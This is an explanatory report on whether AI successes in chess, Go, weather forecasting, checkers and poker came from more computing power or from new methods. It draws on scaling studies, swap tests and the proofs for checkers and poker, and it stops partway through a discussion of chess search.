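# Are "solved" domains compute-bound problems? What scaling has and has not shown

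## What "solved", "compute-bound" and "insight-bound" mean

Since the 1990s, artificial intelligence (AI) systems have matched or beaten human specialists in many fields, including chess, Go and the prediction of protein shapes. People often explain these successes by saying that the field was only waiting for computers to become powerful enough. If that is generally true, forecasters could tell which field will be solved next by watching the price of computing. Otherwise, some fields will stay out of reach, however much anyone spends on hardware, until somebody has a new idea or gathers new data. The dispute is hard to settle partly because people use its main terms, including "solved", in several ways.

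### Three meanings of "solved"

Game theorists call a game solved once someone has proved how it ends when both sides play perfectly. In Hex, where two players race to connect opposite edges of a board, a short argument associated with the mathematician John Nash shows that the first player can always win on a square board, but it does not show how. In October 1988, James Allen and Victor Allis independently proved that the first player can force a win in Connect Four, and gave the strategy. Checkers now also has a proven outcome and a strategy that achieves it. Here, "solved by proof" means that the outcome has been proved and a strategy for achieving it is known.

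People also say "solved" when a machine beats the best humans, which is a far lower bar than perfect play. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but nobody has proved how a perfect game of chess ends. Complete solutions exist only for positions with seven pieces or fewer.

In its loosest sense, "solved" means that a program scores high on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. By 2018 some researchers were describing ImageNet, a benchmark for labelling photographs, as basically solved. That claim covers only one collection of photographs, and a program with the top score may still misread other kinds of pictures. "Expert-level" performance is similarly limited, since it means doing as well as skilled human specialists on a particular test.

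How much computing power helps to solve a game depends on what "solved" means. More computing power helped to beat Kasparov, but it has not come close to proving how chess ends under perfect play. The proof that the first player can always win Hex required no computing.

### Compute and how to count it

"Compute" is the number of arithmetic operations a system uses, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2026) defines a FLOP as a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of floating-point numbers (the format in which computers usually store fractions). A petaFLOP is 10¹⁵ FLOPs. FLOPs in this sense measure the amount of work a machine did, not how fast it did it.

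The quantities are so large that people compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's language model Grok 4 took about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. It also finds that the compute used to train leading language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020, or one order of magnitude about every seventeen months.

Training compute is the computation developers use to build a model. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* counts both the initial training on bulk data and the later fine-tuning. Inference compute is the computation the finished model uses each time somebody runs it. Developers can trade one for the other. *Scaling*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, explains that they can train a very large model that answers at once, or a smaller one that reaches similar quality by working through the problem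 at length.

Raw operation counts don't measure everything users get for their money. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that capacity for running AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks) grew 4.6-fold in one year, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### From a slow program to a slow field

"Compute-bound" comes from computer engineering, where it describes a program whose running time depends on the speed of the processor rather than on memory or input. *Why Systolic Architectures?* (Kung, 1982) calls a task compute-bound if it takes more operations than it has inputs and outputs. Otherwise the task is I/O-bound, meaning limited by input and output. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 tables of numbers in the ordinary way is compute-bound, because it takes about a billion multiplications on three million inputs and outputs. Adding the same tables takes only a million additions,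 so it is I/O-bound. In Kung's example of an I/O-bound task, a machine that receives ten million bytes a second and needs at least two bytes per operation can perform at most five million operations a second, no matter how fast its processor is.

Saying that Go "was compute-bound" applies the term to a whole field rather than a specific procedure. Kung could classify matrix multiplication in advance because he had fixed the procedure. A field has no fixed procedure, so any such claim about it has to specify a method and a compute budget. Without a budget, the term becomes too broad to be useful. Chess would count as compute-bound, for example, because exhaustive search can in principle settle any finite two-player game.

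This report therefore uses the following working definitions, though others exist. A domain is compute-bound if a known method would reach the target with an affordable increase in compute. It is insight-bound if no affordable amount of compute would be enough for known methods to reach the target, so progress needs a new method. It is data-bound if progress needs more observations of the world, which neither compute nor a new method can cheaply supply.

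Suppose an archive wants a program to transcribe handwritten parish registers as well as a trained archivist, who gets 98% of the words right. Method A gets 80% right after 10¹⁸ FLOP of training, and each tenfold increase in compute halves its errors. Method B reaches the same accuracy as A with a hundredth of the compute. The last column shows Method A in an archive with too few transcribed pages for it to learn what some clerks' abbreviations stood for. This adds four errors per hundred words, however long the training runs.

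| Training compute (FLOP) | Method A | Method B | Method A, too few pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 80% | 95% | 76% |
| 10¹⁹ | 90% | 97.5% | 86% |
| 10²⁰ | 95% | 98.8% | 91% |
| 10²¹ | 97.5% | 99.4% | 93.5% |
| 10²² | 98.8% | 99.7% | 94.8% |

These figures can be plotted as curves of accuracy against compute. Method A's curve reaches 98% at about 2×10²¹ FLOP. If somebody can pay for that, transcription is compute-bound. If nobody can pay for more than 10²⁰, Method A stops at 95% and the task is insight-bound until someone invents Method B. Method B's curve has the same shape, but the method needs only a hundredth of the compute for the same accuracy, so it reaches 98% at 2×10¹⁹. With too few pages, Method A's curve flattens out below 96%, and Method B's would flatten at the same height with less compute. The label depends on the date and the budget as well as the task, because the registers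 are the same before and after Method B is invented.

CeSIA notes that performance improves smoothly with compute only while neither model size nor the amount of data is the bottleneck, and that some systems plateau or improve suddenly. A flat stretch might be a permanent ceiling or a pause, and we can't tell which from the curve alone.

A better method also doesn't always shift the curve by a constant distance. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measure this distance as a "compute-equivalent gain", f(C), defined so that the new method with compute C/f(C) performs as well as the old one with compute C. For the archive, f is 100 everywhere. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, with the older LSTM design. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest level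 of performance and 29 times less to reach a more demanding one. They trained only small models, with up to 29 million adjustable numbers, so their figure of about 77 for 2017 compute levels is an extrapolation. If the pattern holds, an idea that looks minor in a small experiment can look decisive in a large one, and the credit it deserves depends on where on the curve one measures.

### Ablations and swap tests

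When a successful system combines new methods with new hardware, the finished system alone doesn't show how much each contributed. An ablation is one way to separate their effects. The experimenter removes one component, keeps the rest, and measures how much performance drops. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, used the term in a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition, by analogy with the removal of tissue in biology. The technique works only if the system still runs without the missing part.

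Combining the results of separate ablations can also overstate the total gain. Gundlach and colleagues measured a set of improvements to language models one at a time and multiplied the gains, which predicted a 21.7-fold saving in compute. Together, the same improvements produced a 7.9-fold saving, evidently because some of their effects overlapped.

A swap test runs old software on new hardware and new software on old hardware. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, did this for the satisfiability problem (SAT), which asks whether some assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes the whole formula true. They took three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019, and ran each on a 1999 Pentium III and on a 2019 Xeon server. Each solver had fifteen minutes for each of 200 problems. On average they solved this many:

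| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 53 | 80 |
| New solvers | 94 | 191 |

New hardware alone added 27 problems and new software alone added 41. Together they added 138, about twice the sum of the separate gains. About half of the progress therefore came from combining the two, so there is no single answer to what percentage was "due to compute". Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms mattered at least as much as hardware, but warn that a different set of problems might give a different result. They also found that the newest solver did surprisingly badly on the old machine, and suspect that its designers had tuned it for modern hardware. A swap test can therefore understate the gains from new software by running it on a machine it wasn't designed for.

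The results for individual solvers are more informative than the averages, because newer hardware helped some solvers far more than others. Grasp, from 1996, solved 73 problems on the old machine and 76 on one twenty years newer. Siege, from 2003, went from 37 to 93. Fichte and colleagues also ran Donald Knuth's textbook versions of an older and a newer method. His plain backtracking solver, which represents the dominant approach of the early 1990s, solved 6 problems on the old machine and 4 on the new one. His version of the approach that replaced it, which learns a new constraint from every dead end, rose from 31 to 98. On the same 200 problems, SAT looks insight-bound with plain backtracking and compute-bound with constraint learning.

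SAT does not seem unusual in this respect. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) reviews studies of linear programming, SAT solving, game playing and deep learning, and reports that better algorithms contributed about as much as better hardware. We can't learn much about data from either kind of test unless the experimenter removes some of it, for example by training the same method on half the pages.

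### The bitter lesson and the case for ideas

The best-known statement in favour of compute is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a two-page essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (the training of programs by trial and reward). It concludes from seventy years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Sutton argues that the cost of computation has fallen exponentially for decades, yet researchers tend to plan as if the supply were fixed. If it were, the way to improve a program would be to build in what humans know about the problem. Doing so works at first, and researchers find it satisfying. But in slightly more time than a typical project lasts, far more compute becomes available, and the hand-built knowledge has made the system too complicated to use it. Progress levels off until a rival approach based on search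 (trying out many possibilities) or learning arrives.

Sutton draws his evidence from four fields. In chess, Deep Blue won by massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. Go programs succeeded the same way twenty years later, and they also learned by playing against themselves. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learn from examples replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

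Search and learning are themselves ideas, and somebody had to make them work. Sutton concedes this about speech recognition when he writes that massive computation became available and "a means was found to put it to good use". CeSIA reads him as warning only against engineering that encodes knowledge of one particular domain, not against general improvements in the use of compute, such as the Transformer. On this reading, his lesson is about which insights last, and a field could still be insight-bound for decades before someone finds a scalable method.

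Sutton lists successes but no field in which search and learning received abundant compute and still fell short, so his selection of examples cannot show how often the approach fails. The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts the pattern but asks which problems are similar enough to search and to learning for it to hold.

The opposing view is that ideas are the scarce input and that researchers already have more compute than they use well. Some of the evidence comes from Stanford University's DAWNBench contest, which opened in October 2017 and had teams compete to train an ImageNet classifier quickly and cheaply. The baseline took ten days and cost $1,112. In less than a year, a team from fast.ai had cut that to 18 minutes and $35. Part of the speedup came from more and better chips, and the winners paid discounted rates for their machines. But training time on the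 same single Google chip also fell, from twelve and a half hours to under three. Practitioners already knew the main techniques and mostly had not bothered to use them. Proponents of this view argue that researchers who were desperate for compute would not have wasted it that way.

This is decent evidence about ImageNet and weaker evidence about anything harder. By then ImageNet was a small problem, needing about 10,000 times less compute than DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo. Wasting compute can also be rational. If a bigger machine costs less than six months of an engineer's time, buying it makes sense even for a team held back by compute.

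The shape of the curve relating performance to compute gives a better argument for ideas. If a method needs ten times as much compute for each equal step in performance as for the last, a hundredfold increase in hardware yields two steps, and a method whose compute needs grow more slowly will soon overtake it. The widening gap between the LSTM and the Transformer is a small example.

How researchers find such a method is still disputed. If ideas that look promising usually work, a stalled field needs someone to think of one. But if most of them fail, researchers can find a good one only by running a great many experiments, so the supply of good ideas also depends on compute.

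## Five fields measured together, and the case of weather forecasting

The curves in the previous section were invented or came from small experiments. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, looked for the same kind of curve in the history of five real fields: chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. For each field, they collected records of successive systems' performance and compute, and fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of compute. The slope of the line is the improvement that went with each tenfold increase in compute. R² is the share of the variation in performance that the line accounts for.

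The data for the five fields differ a good deal in quality. Thompson and colleagues rated chess programs from 1957 to 2019 by Elo, a scale on which a 200-point lead means an expected score of about 76%, and measured compute by the number of positions examined per second. Their Go data start in 1990 because they found little information about early hardware. The weather data come from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), whose three-day temperature forecasts had an average error of 5.8°F in 1972 and 3.0°F in 2017. For weather, "compute" means the capacity of NOAA's whole computing system, not the computation used for one forecast.

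The protein predictions came from CASP, a recurring contest whose main score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. About 200 papers gave usable compute figures for only five systems, and two of those were successive versions of DeepMind's AlphaFold with very different designs. For oil, Thompson and colleagues had hoped to study four companies but ended up studying only BP's exploratory offshore wells. Companies drill the easy places first, so BP's success rate at any given level of compute fell by 14 percentage points a year. Thompson and colleagues removed that trend before fitting the line.

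| Field | Data points | Variation explained by compute | Gain per tenfold increase in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 88% | 242 Elo |
| Go | 104 | 49% | 246 Elo |
| Weather, 3 to 7 days ahead | 18 to 22 | 73–94% | about a third of a degree Fahrenheit |
| Protein folding | 5 | 87% | 6.7 GDT_TS points |
| Oil drilling (BP only) | 33 | 85%, after removing the trend | 43 percentage points |

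In all five fields, each equal gain in performance required multiplying the compute again. In game search, this is because the number of positions multiplies with each additional move ahead. If each player has ten possible moves, looking four moves ahead means evaluating 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means evaluating a million.

Progress still looked steady from year to year because compute was growing exponentially. In chess, it grew by 38% a year, or about tenfold every seven years. Falling chip prices made much of this growth affordable, and Thompson and colleagues worry that progress in many fields will become too expensive as prices fall more slowly.

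The shape of the curve is less certain. Economists usually assume a power law, in which multiplying an input by ten multiplies the output by a fixed factor. Thompson and colleagues present their result as a departure from that assumption, but they also fitted power laws to the same records, and these did about as well, explaining 80% of the variation in chess and 63% in Go. The exponents were small, between 0.02 and 0.11. At 0.05, ten times the compute raises output by only 12%, so the practical conclusion hardly changes. The scaling laws for language models are also power laws.

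### Why the regression can't separate compute from ideas

Compute and performance would rise together if compute caused the improvement, but also if hardware and ideas had both been improving steadily over the same decades.

In a hypothetical game, each tenfold increase in compute truly adds 100 Elo, and better ideas add another 20 Elo a year on any hardware. Compute grows by 38% a year, as it did in chess. That is 0.14 orders of magnitude, so compute adds 14 Elo a year and the total gain is 34 Elo a year.

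| Year | Compute, relative to the start | Elo from compute | Elo from ideas | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 25 | 140 | 200 | 340 |
| 20 | 630 | 280 | 400 | 680 |
| 30 | 16,000 | 420 | 600 | 1,020 |

Compute supplied 14 of every 34 points gained, or 41%, but it appears to explain 100% of the variation when the total gain is plotted against the logarithm of compute. Every ten years bring 1.4 orders of magnitude more compute and 340 Elo, so the plot is a perfectly straight line with a slope of about 243 Elo per tenfold increase in compute.

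The invented slope is almost exactly the one Thompson and colleagues found for real chess, but many other mixtures of gains from compute and ideas would produce it too. The plot would look identical if ideas had added nothing and each tenfold increase in compute had added 243 Elo. Including the calendar year in the regression wouldn't separate the two effects, because in this example the logarithm of compute rises by the same amount every year.

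In practice, compute grows unevenly, jumping whenever somebody buys a new machine, which helps to partly separate its effect from that of steady progress in ideas. If compute matters, performance should improve most when compute jumps, whereas progress in ideas should show up either way. Thompson and colleagues ran this check in an appendix. In chess, the gain per tenfold increase in compute fell from 242 Elo to 93, an estimate only weakly distinguishable from zero, and compute explained just 3% of the variation. Go held up much better, at 209 Elo. BP's gain halved to 22 percentage points. Among the weather forecasts, only those for three days ahead still showed a clear effect, of about a fifth of a degree. Thompson and colleagues point out that the check is severe because it misses any gain that arrives later than the hardware, and programmers may need time to exploit a new machine.

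Their main defence is that engineers in these fields have already shown by experiment that compute improves performance. NOAA's staff can take a forecast that has to finish in one hour, let it run for two, and see whether it gets better. The results then form part of the case for funding a faster computer. Thompson and colleagues add that the owners of these systems would hardly have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on hardware if it made no difference.

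This is good evidence that compute helped, but it doesn't show how much. The 242 Elo figure comes from the historical record, where hardware and software changed together, and not from experiments of this kind. Deep Blue's designers estimated that each tenfold increase in speed would add about 200 Elo. At that rate, compute would have supplied roughly three quarters of the 38 Elo a year that chess programs gained. But Thompson and colleagues also cite a swap test suggesting that modern software could have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 computer.

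They concede that their totals cover more than hardware. In their conclusion, they attribute half or more of the improvement to "computing power (and implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it)". An algorithm invented to use a bigger machine therefore counts towards compute. That's reasonable in a historical account, since nobody would have needed the algorithm without the machine. But a forecaster who wants to know whether buying hardware will be enough needs the two separated.

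### Why finer forecasts cost so much

Weather forecasting is a good field for trying to separate them. It is well understood how much compute its traditional method needs, and since 2022 there has been a rival that needs far less for each forecast.

The traditional method, numerical weather prediction, starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. A program divides the air into boxes and stores the temperature, wind, pressure and humidity in each one. It then uses the equations of atmospheric motion to calculate what those values will be a short time later, and repeats the calculation until it reaches the time being forecast.

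Smaller boxes represent mountains and storms better, but they require more computation. According to Thompson and colleagues, doubling the resolution takes eight times as much computation, because halving the spacing in three dimensions produces 2³ times as many boxes. Forecasters who keep the number of vertical layers fixed get about the same figure, because they have four times as many boxes and generally need time steps half as long.

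The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which runs the leading global physics model, narrowed the model's grid boxes from 210 km in 1979 to 9 km in 2016. By the eightfold rule, that change alone multiplied the compute by nearly 13,000. Meteorologists commonly aim for a 1 km grid with more layers and variables, which would multiply the compute by another 2,000. They also run each forecast many times from slightly different starting points to see how far the outcomes spread, and such an ensemble can multiply the compute by 50 to 100.

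Under the eightfold rule, ten times the compute allows boxes a little under half as wide. In NOAA's record, each tenfold increase reduced error by a third of a degree. At that rate, removing one more full degree would take a thousand times the compute.

But forecasts also improved for reasons other than hardware. Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, put the long-run gain at roughly a day of useful lead time per decade, and attribute it to better observations, better ways of feeding observations into the models, better physics and advances in computing. NOAA's supercomputers and the weather satellites improved over the same decades, so a regression on compute alone will attribute some of the satellites' contribution to compute, as happened with the contribution of ideas in the invented game.

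### Forecasts learned from past weather

More compute improves a physics model, but an archive of past weather helps only if researchers use it to study the model's errors and rewrite the model. *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) describes a neural network that Google DeepMind trained directly on 39 years of past weather, without giving it any equations of motion. The network takes in the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, each described by about 235 million numbers, and predicts the state six hours from now. It produces a ten-day forecast in forty of these steps, with each prediction fed back in as input for the next.

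GraphCast produces a forecast in less than a minute on a single chip, while ECMWF's high-resolution physics forecast, HRES, takes around an hour on a supercomputer. Lam and colleagues compared the two on 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time, and GraphCast was significantly more accurate on 90% of them. HRES did better mainly in the stratosphere.

Google DeepMind followed GraphCast with GenCast, which generates an ensemble of forecasts instead of a single one. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and Alet reported in *GenCast* (2023) that the model beat ECMWF's physics ensemble on 97.4% of 1,320 targets. However, the comparison scored GenCast against ERA5, the archive it had trained on, and the physics ensemble against ECMWF's own analysis. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025), which introduced a successor, describes GenCast as the first learned ensemble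 to do significantly better than ECMWF's at high resolution.

ECMWF has since built its own learned system, AIFS, which went into full operation on 25 February 2025. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) reports that training takes about three days. A ten-day forecast takes two and a half minutes on one graphics chip. *Beyond Resolution* (2025) puts the energy efficiency of AIFS at about 1,000 times that of conventional systems.

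Some of that saving comes from coarser output. The grid of GraphCast and AIFS is two and a half times as coarse as that of HRES, and by the eightfold rule a physics model on their grid would use about a sixteenth of the compute that HRES uses. Training GraphCast also took 32 chips about four weeks, as much chip time as 1.3 million one-minute forecasts. Neither the coarser grid nor the training comes close to cancelling the saving on each forecast.

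Within a decade of 2015, a method that needed less compute overtook the existing approach to weather prediction. A forecaster in 2015 could still reasonably have called the problem compute-bound, because the existing method was well understood, its forecasts improved smoothly with more compute, and anyone could work out roughly how much compute the next improvement would need.

### What the learned models owe to physics

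Physics models and supercomputers also produced much of the learned models' training data. Weather stations, balloons and satellites observe the atmosphere only in patches. To fill the gaps, ECMWF made ERA5, an hour-by-hour reconstruction, or reanalysis, of the world's weather. A 2016 version of ECMWF's physics model makes a short forecast, and a procedure called data assimilation adjusts it to fit twelve hours of observations. Repeating this across decades of observations gives a complete record, including for places where nobody was measuring.

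Lam and colleagues do not regard learned forecasting as a replacement for traditional methods, and they write that it "depends critically" on data assimilated in this way. Counting only the compute used by the finished network therefore leaves out the supercomputer time used to produce ERA5.

Learned weather forecasting is partly distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The learned model can still make better forecasts than the physics model it learns from. When GraphCast learns to predict the weather six hours ahead, its target is ERA5's map for that later time, which has already been corrected with real observations wherever the physics model drifted from them.

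AIFS still depends on the physics system whenever it runs. ECMWF fine-tuned AIFS on the starting states it prepares for its physics forecasts. Each member of the AIFS ensemble also begins from those states, as *Multivariate phase-space interpretation of ensemble forecasts* (2026) describes. Other researchers have begun building models that forecast directly from observations, which would remove this dependence.

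More data alone can improve a learned model. Lam and colleagues trained four versions of GraphCast on archives ending in successive years and tested each on the weather of 2021. The version trained on data through 2020 did better than the one trained on data through 2017. The researchers suspect it had learned recent weather trends.

### Extremes and records

Learned models and physics models are more evenly matched on extreme weather, when people need forecasts most. Messori and colleagues reviewed 73 peer-reviewed studies that compared the two on extremes. Learned models mostly did better at forecasting hot and cold spells and the paths of tropical cyclones, while physics models usually did better on cyclone strength and the highest winds in a storm. Results for heavy rain were mixed.

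The weakness on intensity comes partly from how researchers train these models. A network trained to minimise squared error does best by predicting the average of the possible outcomes. If a storm might hit either of two towns, the average is a moderate wind in both. A sharp forecast that puts the storm in the wrong town adds a large error in each town, so blurred forecasts score well. To see whether blurring explained GraphCast's lead over HRES, Lam and colleagues blurred each model's forecasts by the amount that most improved its score. GraphCast still scored better on 88% of the targets.

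Record-breaking weather is even harder to forecast, because a learned model's training data contain nothing as extreme for that place. Messori and colleagues describe a test by Zhang and colleagues (2026) as the most comprehensive so far. It covered every point on the map where the weather in 2018 or 2020 broke a record from the training period, including 162,751 heat records on land in 2020 alone. The learned models had mostly beaten HRES across all weather, but on these records HRES beat GraphCast and two other learned models at nearly all lead times, for heat, cold and wind.

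Two preprints from October 2026 dispute what this implies. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) object that GraphCast predicts an average of possible outcomes while HRES predicts a single one, so comparing them on extremes confuses the type of forecast with its quality. They instead compared ensembles on land temperatures in 2022. Google DeepMind's WeatherNext 2 scored 24% better than ECMWF's physics ensemble at predicting three days ahead whether a heat record would be broken.

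Wessel and colleagues also counted the records that were hotter than every forecast in an ensemble. These made up 39–45% of records for the physics ensemble and 9–17% for WeatherNext 2. A standard statistical correction lowered the physics ensemble's share to 9–16%, although its overall scores on extremes were still worse than WeatherNext 2's. Much of the difference in missed records therefore seems to come from errors that forecasters can correct without a neural network.

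Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, tested four learned ensembles on records set in the same year. In two-day forecasts, all four beat the physics ensemble, by 18–34% on record heat and 34–41% on record cold. On wind, three beat it by 16–19%, while the fourth, a deliberately small version of GenCast, did 29% worse.

When Van Velthoven and colleagues checked the forecasts against ECMWF's operational analysis instead of ERA5, three of the four learned ensembles generally lost their lead on heat that only just broke the record, though they mostly regained it on more extreme heat. About 99% of WeatherNext 2's advantage on record heat two days ahead came from occasions when no record was broken, which means it raised fewer false alarms but was hardly better on the records that did fall. Both preprints cover only one year. Still, they make it hard to argue that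 learned models can't forecast heat beyond local records, though the evidence for wind is weaker.

A local record may also be less unusual globally. Messori and colleagues cite work by Sun and colleagues on the 2024 rainfall in Dubai, which was about twice the heaviest in the training data for that region. GraphCast and AIFS forecast it up to eight days ahead, apparently because similar storms had happened elsewhere in the world. Sun and colleagues had earlier trained a model called FourCastNet on data with strong tropical cyclones removed, and it had trouble predicting the most powerful class of storm. So the training data does limit what these models can forecast, but the relevant data covers the whole world, not just the region being forecast.

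Some of the largest gains come from combining physics models with learned ones. In ECMWF's 2025 real-time competition for forecasts some weeks ahead, the best entry applied learned corrections to both the physics forecasts and those of AIFS. It beat six national and international forecasting centres as well as AIFS on its own. In a study of the July 2023 floods in North China, researchers ran a detailed regional physics model inside a learned global forecast. They could usefully predict the heaviest rain 8.5 days ahead, compared with 3 days when a physics model supplied the global forecast.

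### The limit that chaos sets

No measurement of the atmosphere is perfect, and with both methods, small errors in the starting state grow until the forecast is no better than the seasonal average. In the tests by Van Velthoven and colleagues, the learned ensembles' lead on record heat shrank from 18–34% two days ahead to 2–10% at ten days.

Suppose that errors doubled every two days. Halving the error in the starting state would then extend the useful forecast by two days, and extending it by ten days would require a starting error 32 times smaller. That would take a lot of resources, but there would be no fixed limit on how far ahead forecasts could reach.

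In the real atmosphere, errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large weather systems. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that each further refinement may therefore extend the forecast by less than the one before. If the first halving added two days, the second one day, the third half a day, and so on, the total gain would never exceed four days. Meteorologists commonly put the limit for forecasting day-to-day weather at about two weeks. Within that limit, better observations of the starting state can still lengthen the forecast, so the problem is partly data-bound. Beyond it, forecasters can estimate the odds of a warm or wet spell, but they cannot predict the weather on a particular day, however much compute, insight or data they have.

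## Checkers, poker and chess

A game's rules contain all the information a program needs to play it, so a shortage of observations can't limit the program as it can limit a weather forecaster. The only possible limits are compute and methods, which makes games the best place to look for a domain limited by compute alone.

### Checkers

Checkers has about 5×10²⁰ possible positions. In *Checkers Is Solved*, Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) announced a proof that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw. They call this a weak solution. A strong solution would give the result of every position that can arise, and nobody has one for checkers.

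The proof combines two kinds of search. The first works backwards from finished games. If only one piece is left on the board, its owner has won. Every two-piece position leads either to a one-piece position, whose result is already known, or to endless repetition, which is a draw. Once the program has labelled all the two-piece positions, it can label the three-piece positions in the same way, and so on. Schaeffer and colleagues continued up to ten pieces, producing a database of 39 trillion positions, compressed into 237 gigabytes.

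The second search starts from the opening and works forwards until every line of play reaches the database. Players must capture when they can, so the number of pieces soon falls to ten. To show that one side can avoid losing, the program needs only one adequate move for that side in each position, though it must answer every reply by the opponent. This let it ignore most of the game, and it had to settle only 19 of about 300 three-move openings. The stored part of the proof contains about 10⁷ positions, and each required a further search of about 10⁷ positions, so the forward search examined roughly 10¹⁴ positions in total.

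Neither kind of search would have been feasible alone. A database of the whole game would fill about 10¹⁸ bytes even with excellent compression. Forward search without a database would have to examine about 10²¹ positions, even under assumptions that Schaeffer and colleagues call unreasonably optimistic. Combining the two saved about seven orders of magnitude.

The work also had to wait for hardware. It began in 1989, and the databases for up to eight pieces took until 1996. IEEE Spectrum's *Checkers solved* reports that Schaeffer then suspended the project because he thought available computers lacked the processing power and memory to go further. When his team started again in 2001, the eight-piece databases took only a month to compute, about eighty times faster than before. *Building the Checkers 10-Piece Endgame Databases*, by Schaeffer, Björnsson and colleagues, dates the original eight-piece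 databases to 1993, which would make the speedup about fifty times. The ten-piece databases hold almost ninety times as many positions, and the team completed them in 2005. According to Scientific American's *Computers Solve Checkers*, the program traced the last branches of the proof in April 2007.

Building the databases was strictly compute-bound. The team had a working method, stopped because its computers were too small, and resumed once computers had improved. The forward search was less clearly compute-bound, because the team began writing it only in 2001 and it relied on newer methods. These were a memory-saving algorithm from 2002 and a new way to handle positions reachable by two different routes, which ordinary search can wrongly score as draws. Nobody has tested whether the methods of 1996 could have finished the proof on the computers of 2007.

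Beating people took much less computation than the proof. The team's playing program, Chinook, narrowly lost a title match to the world champion, Marion Tinsley, in 1992. By 1996, eleven years before the proof, it was much stronger than any human.

### Heads-up limit hold'em

Poker adds hidden cards. How a player should bet depends on what the opponent probably holds, which the player must infer from the opponent's bets. But how the opponent bets with each possible hand depends on what they expect the player to do. A player must also bluff unpredictably, because an opponent can exploit any fixed habit. A solution therefore has to give probabilities for each action in every situation, chosen so that an opponent gains nothing from knowing them.

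*Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) describes such a solution for two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes, which the team first announced in 2015. It builds on counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), in which a program repeatedly works through the whole game, playing both sides. At each decision, the program keeps a running total of how much better each action would have done than the strategy it was using. This total is the action's "regret". On the next pass, the program chooses among the actions with positive regret, in proportion to their totals. The average of its strategies over many passes approaches a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

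The new algorithm, CFR+, resets negative totals to zero. Suppose raising did badly in early passes and has a total regret of −50, but would now gain 10 on every pass. With CFR, the program doesn't raise until the total becomes positive, which takes six passes. CFR+ starts from zero instead, so the program begins raising after one pass. CFR+ has no better mathematical guarantee than CFR on how fast it converges, but in practice it is drastically faster. Bowling and colleagues say that it can solve games a thousand times larger than anyone could before.

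Even with CFR+, the calculation took 900 core-years, the work one processor core would do in 900 years. The team spread it over 4,800 processors for 68 days. The calculation also needed compression, which cut the storage from about 288 terabytes to 12.

Researchers measure how far a strategy falls short of perfect play by its exploitability, the average amount it would lose to an opponent who knew it completely and played the best possible response. The hold'em strategy would lose 0.986 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand, or about a cent if the big blind were $10. The game counts as "essentially" solved if the loss is below one thousandth of a big blind. According to lecture slides from Swarthmore College, this is because luck matters so much in poker that the program would still have about a 5% chance of being ahead after a lifetime of hands against this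 ideal opponent.

At the computing budgets of the time, hold'em seems to have been limited by the lack of a good enough algorithm until somebody invented CFR+. It was then compute-bound, but only briefly, because CFR+ could reach the target in ten weeks on a large academic cluster. A better algorithm and more computing power could not replace each other. CFR+ would have needed centuries on a desktop computer, and the older algorithm had never solved a game close to this size.

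### How chess programs choose a move

Checkers has about 5×10²⁰ positions, roughly the square root of the number in chess, which is somewhere between 10⁴⁰ and 10⁵⁰. The forward search in checkers examined about 10¹⁴ positions, which cut the exponent by a third. If chess has 10⁴⁵ positions, a proof that cut the exponent by the same fraction would have to search 10³⁰, which would take a million machines as fast as Deep Blue about 160 million years. Schaeffer and colleagues expect chess to remain unsolved for a long time unless someone invents a new technology.

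Playing chess well is much easier than solving it. A chess program looks a limited number of moves ahead, scores each position it reaches, and assumes that each side will pick the moves that lead to the best score for itself. Programmers measure search depth in plies, where a ply is one move by one player. The score comes from an evaluation function, which traditionally counts the pieces and adjusts for factors such as king safety.

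A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so each extra ply of a full search multiplies the work by 35. Programs avoid most of this work with alpha-beta pruning. If one reply to a move wins the queen, the program can discard the move without looking at the other replies. When the program examines the best moves first, it needs to search only about the square root of the full number of positions, so it can search twice as deep with the same amount of computation. The square root of 35 is about six, and *Deep Blue System Overview* (Hsu, Campbell and Hoane, 1995) also gives a sixfold increase in speed as the requirement for searching one ply deeper.

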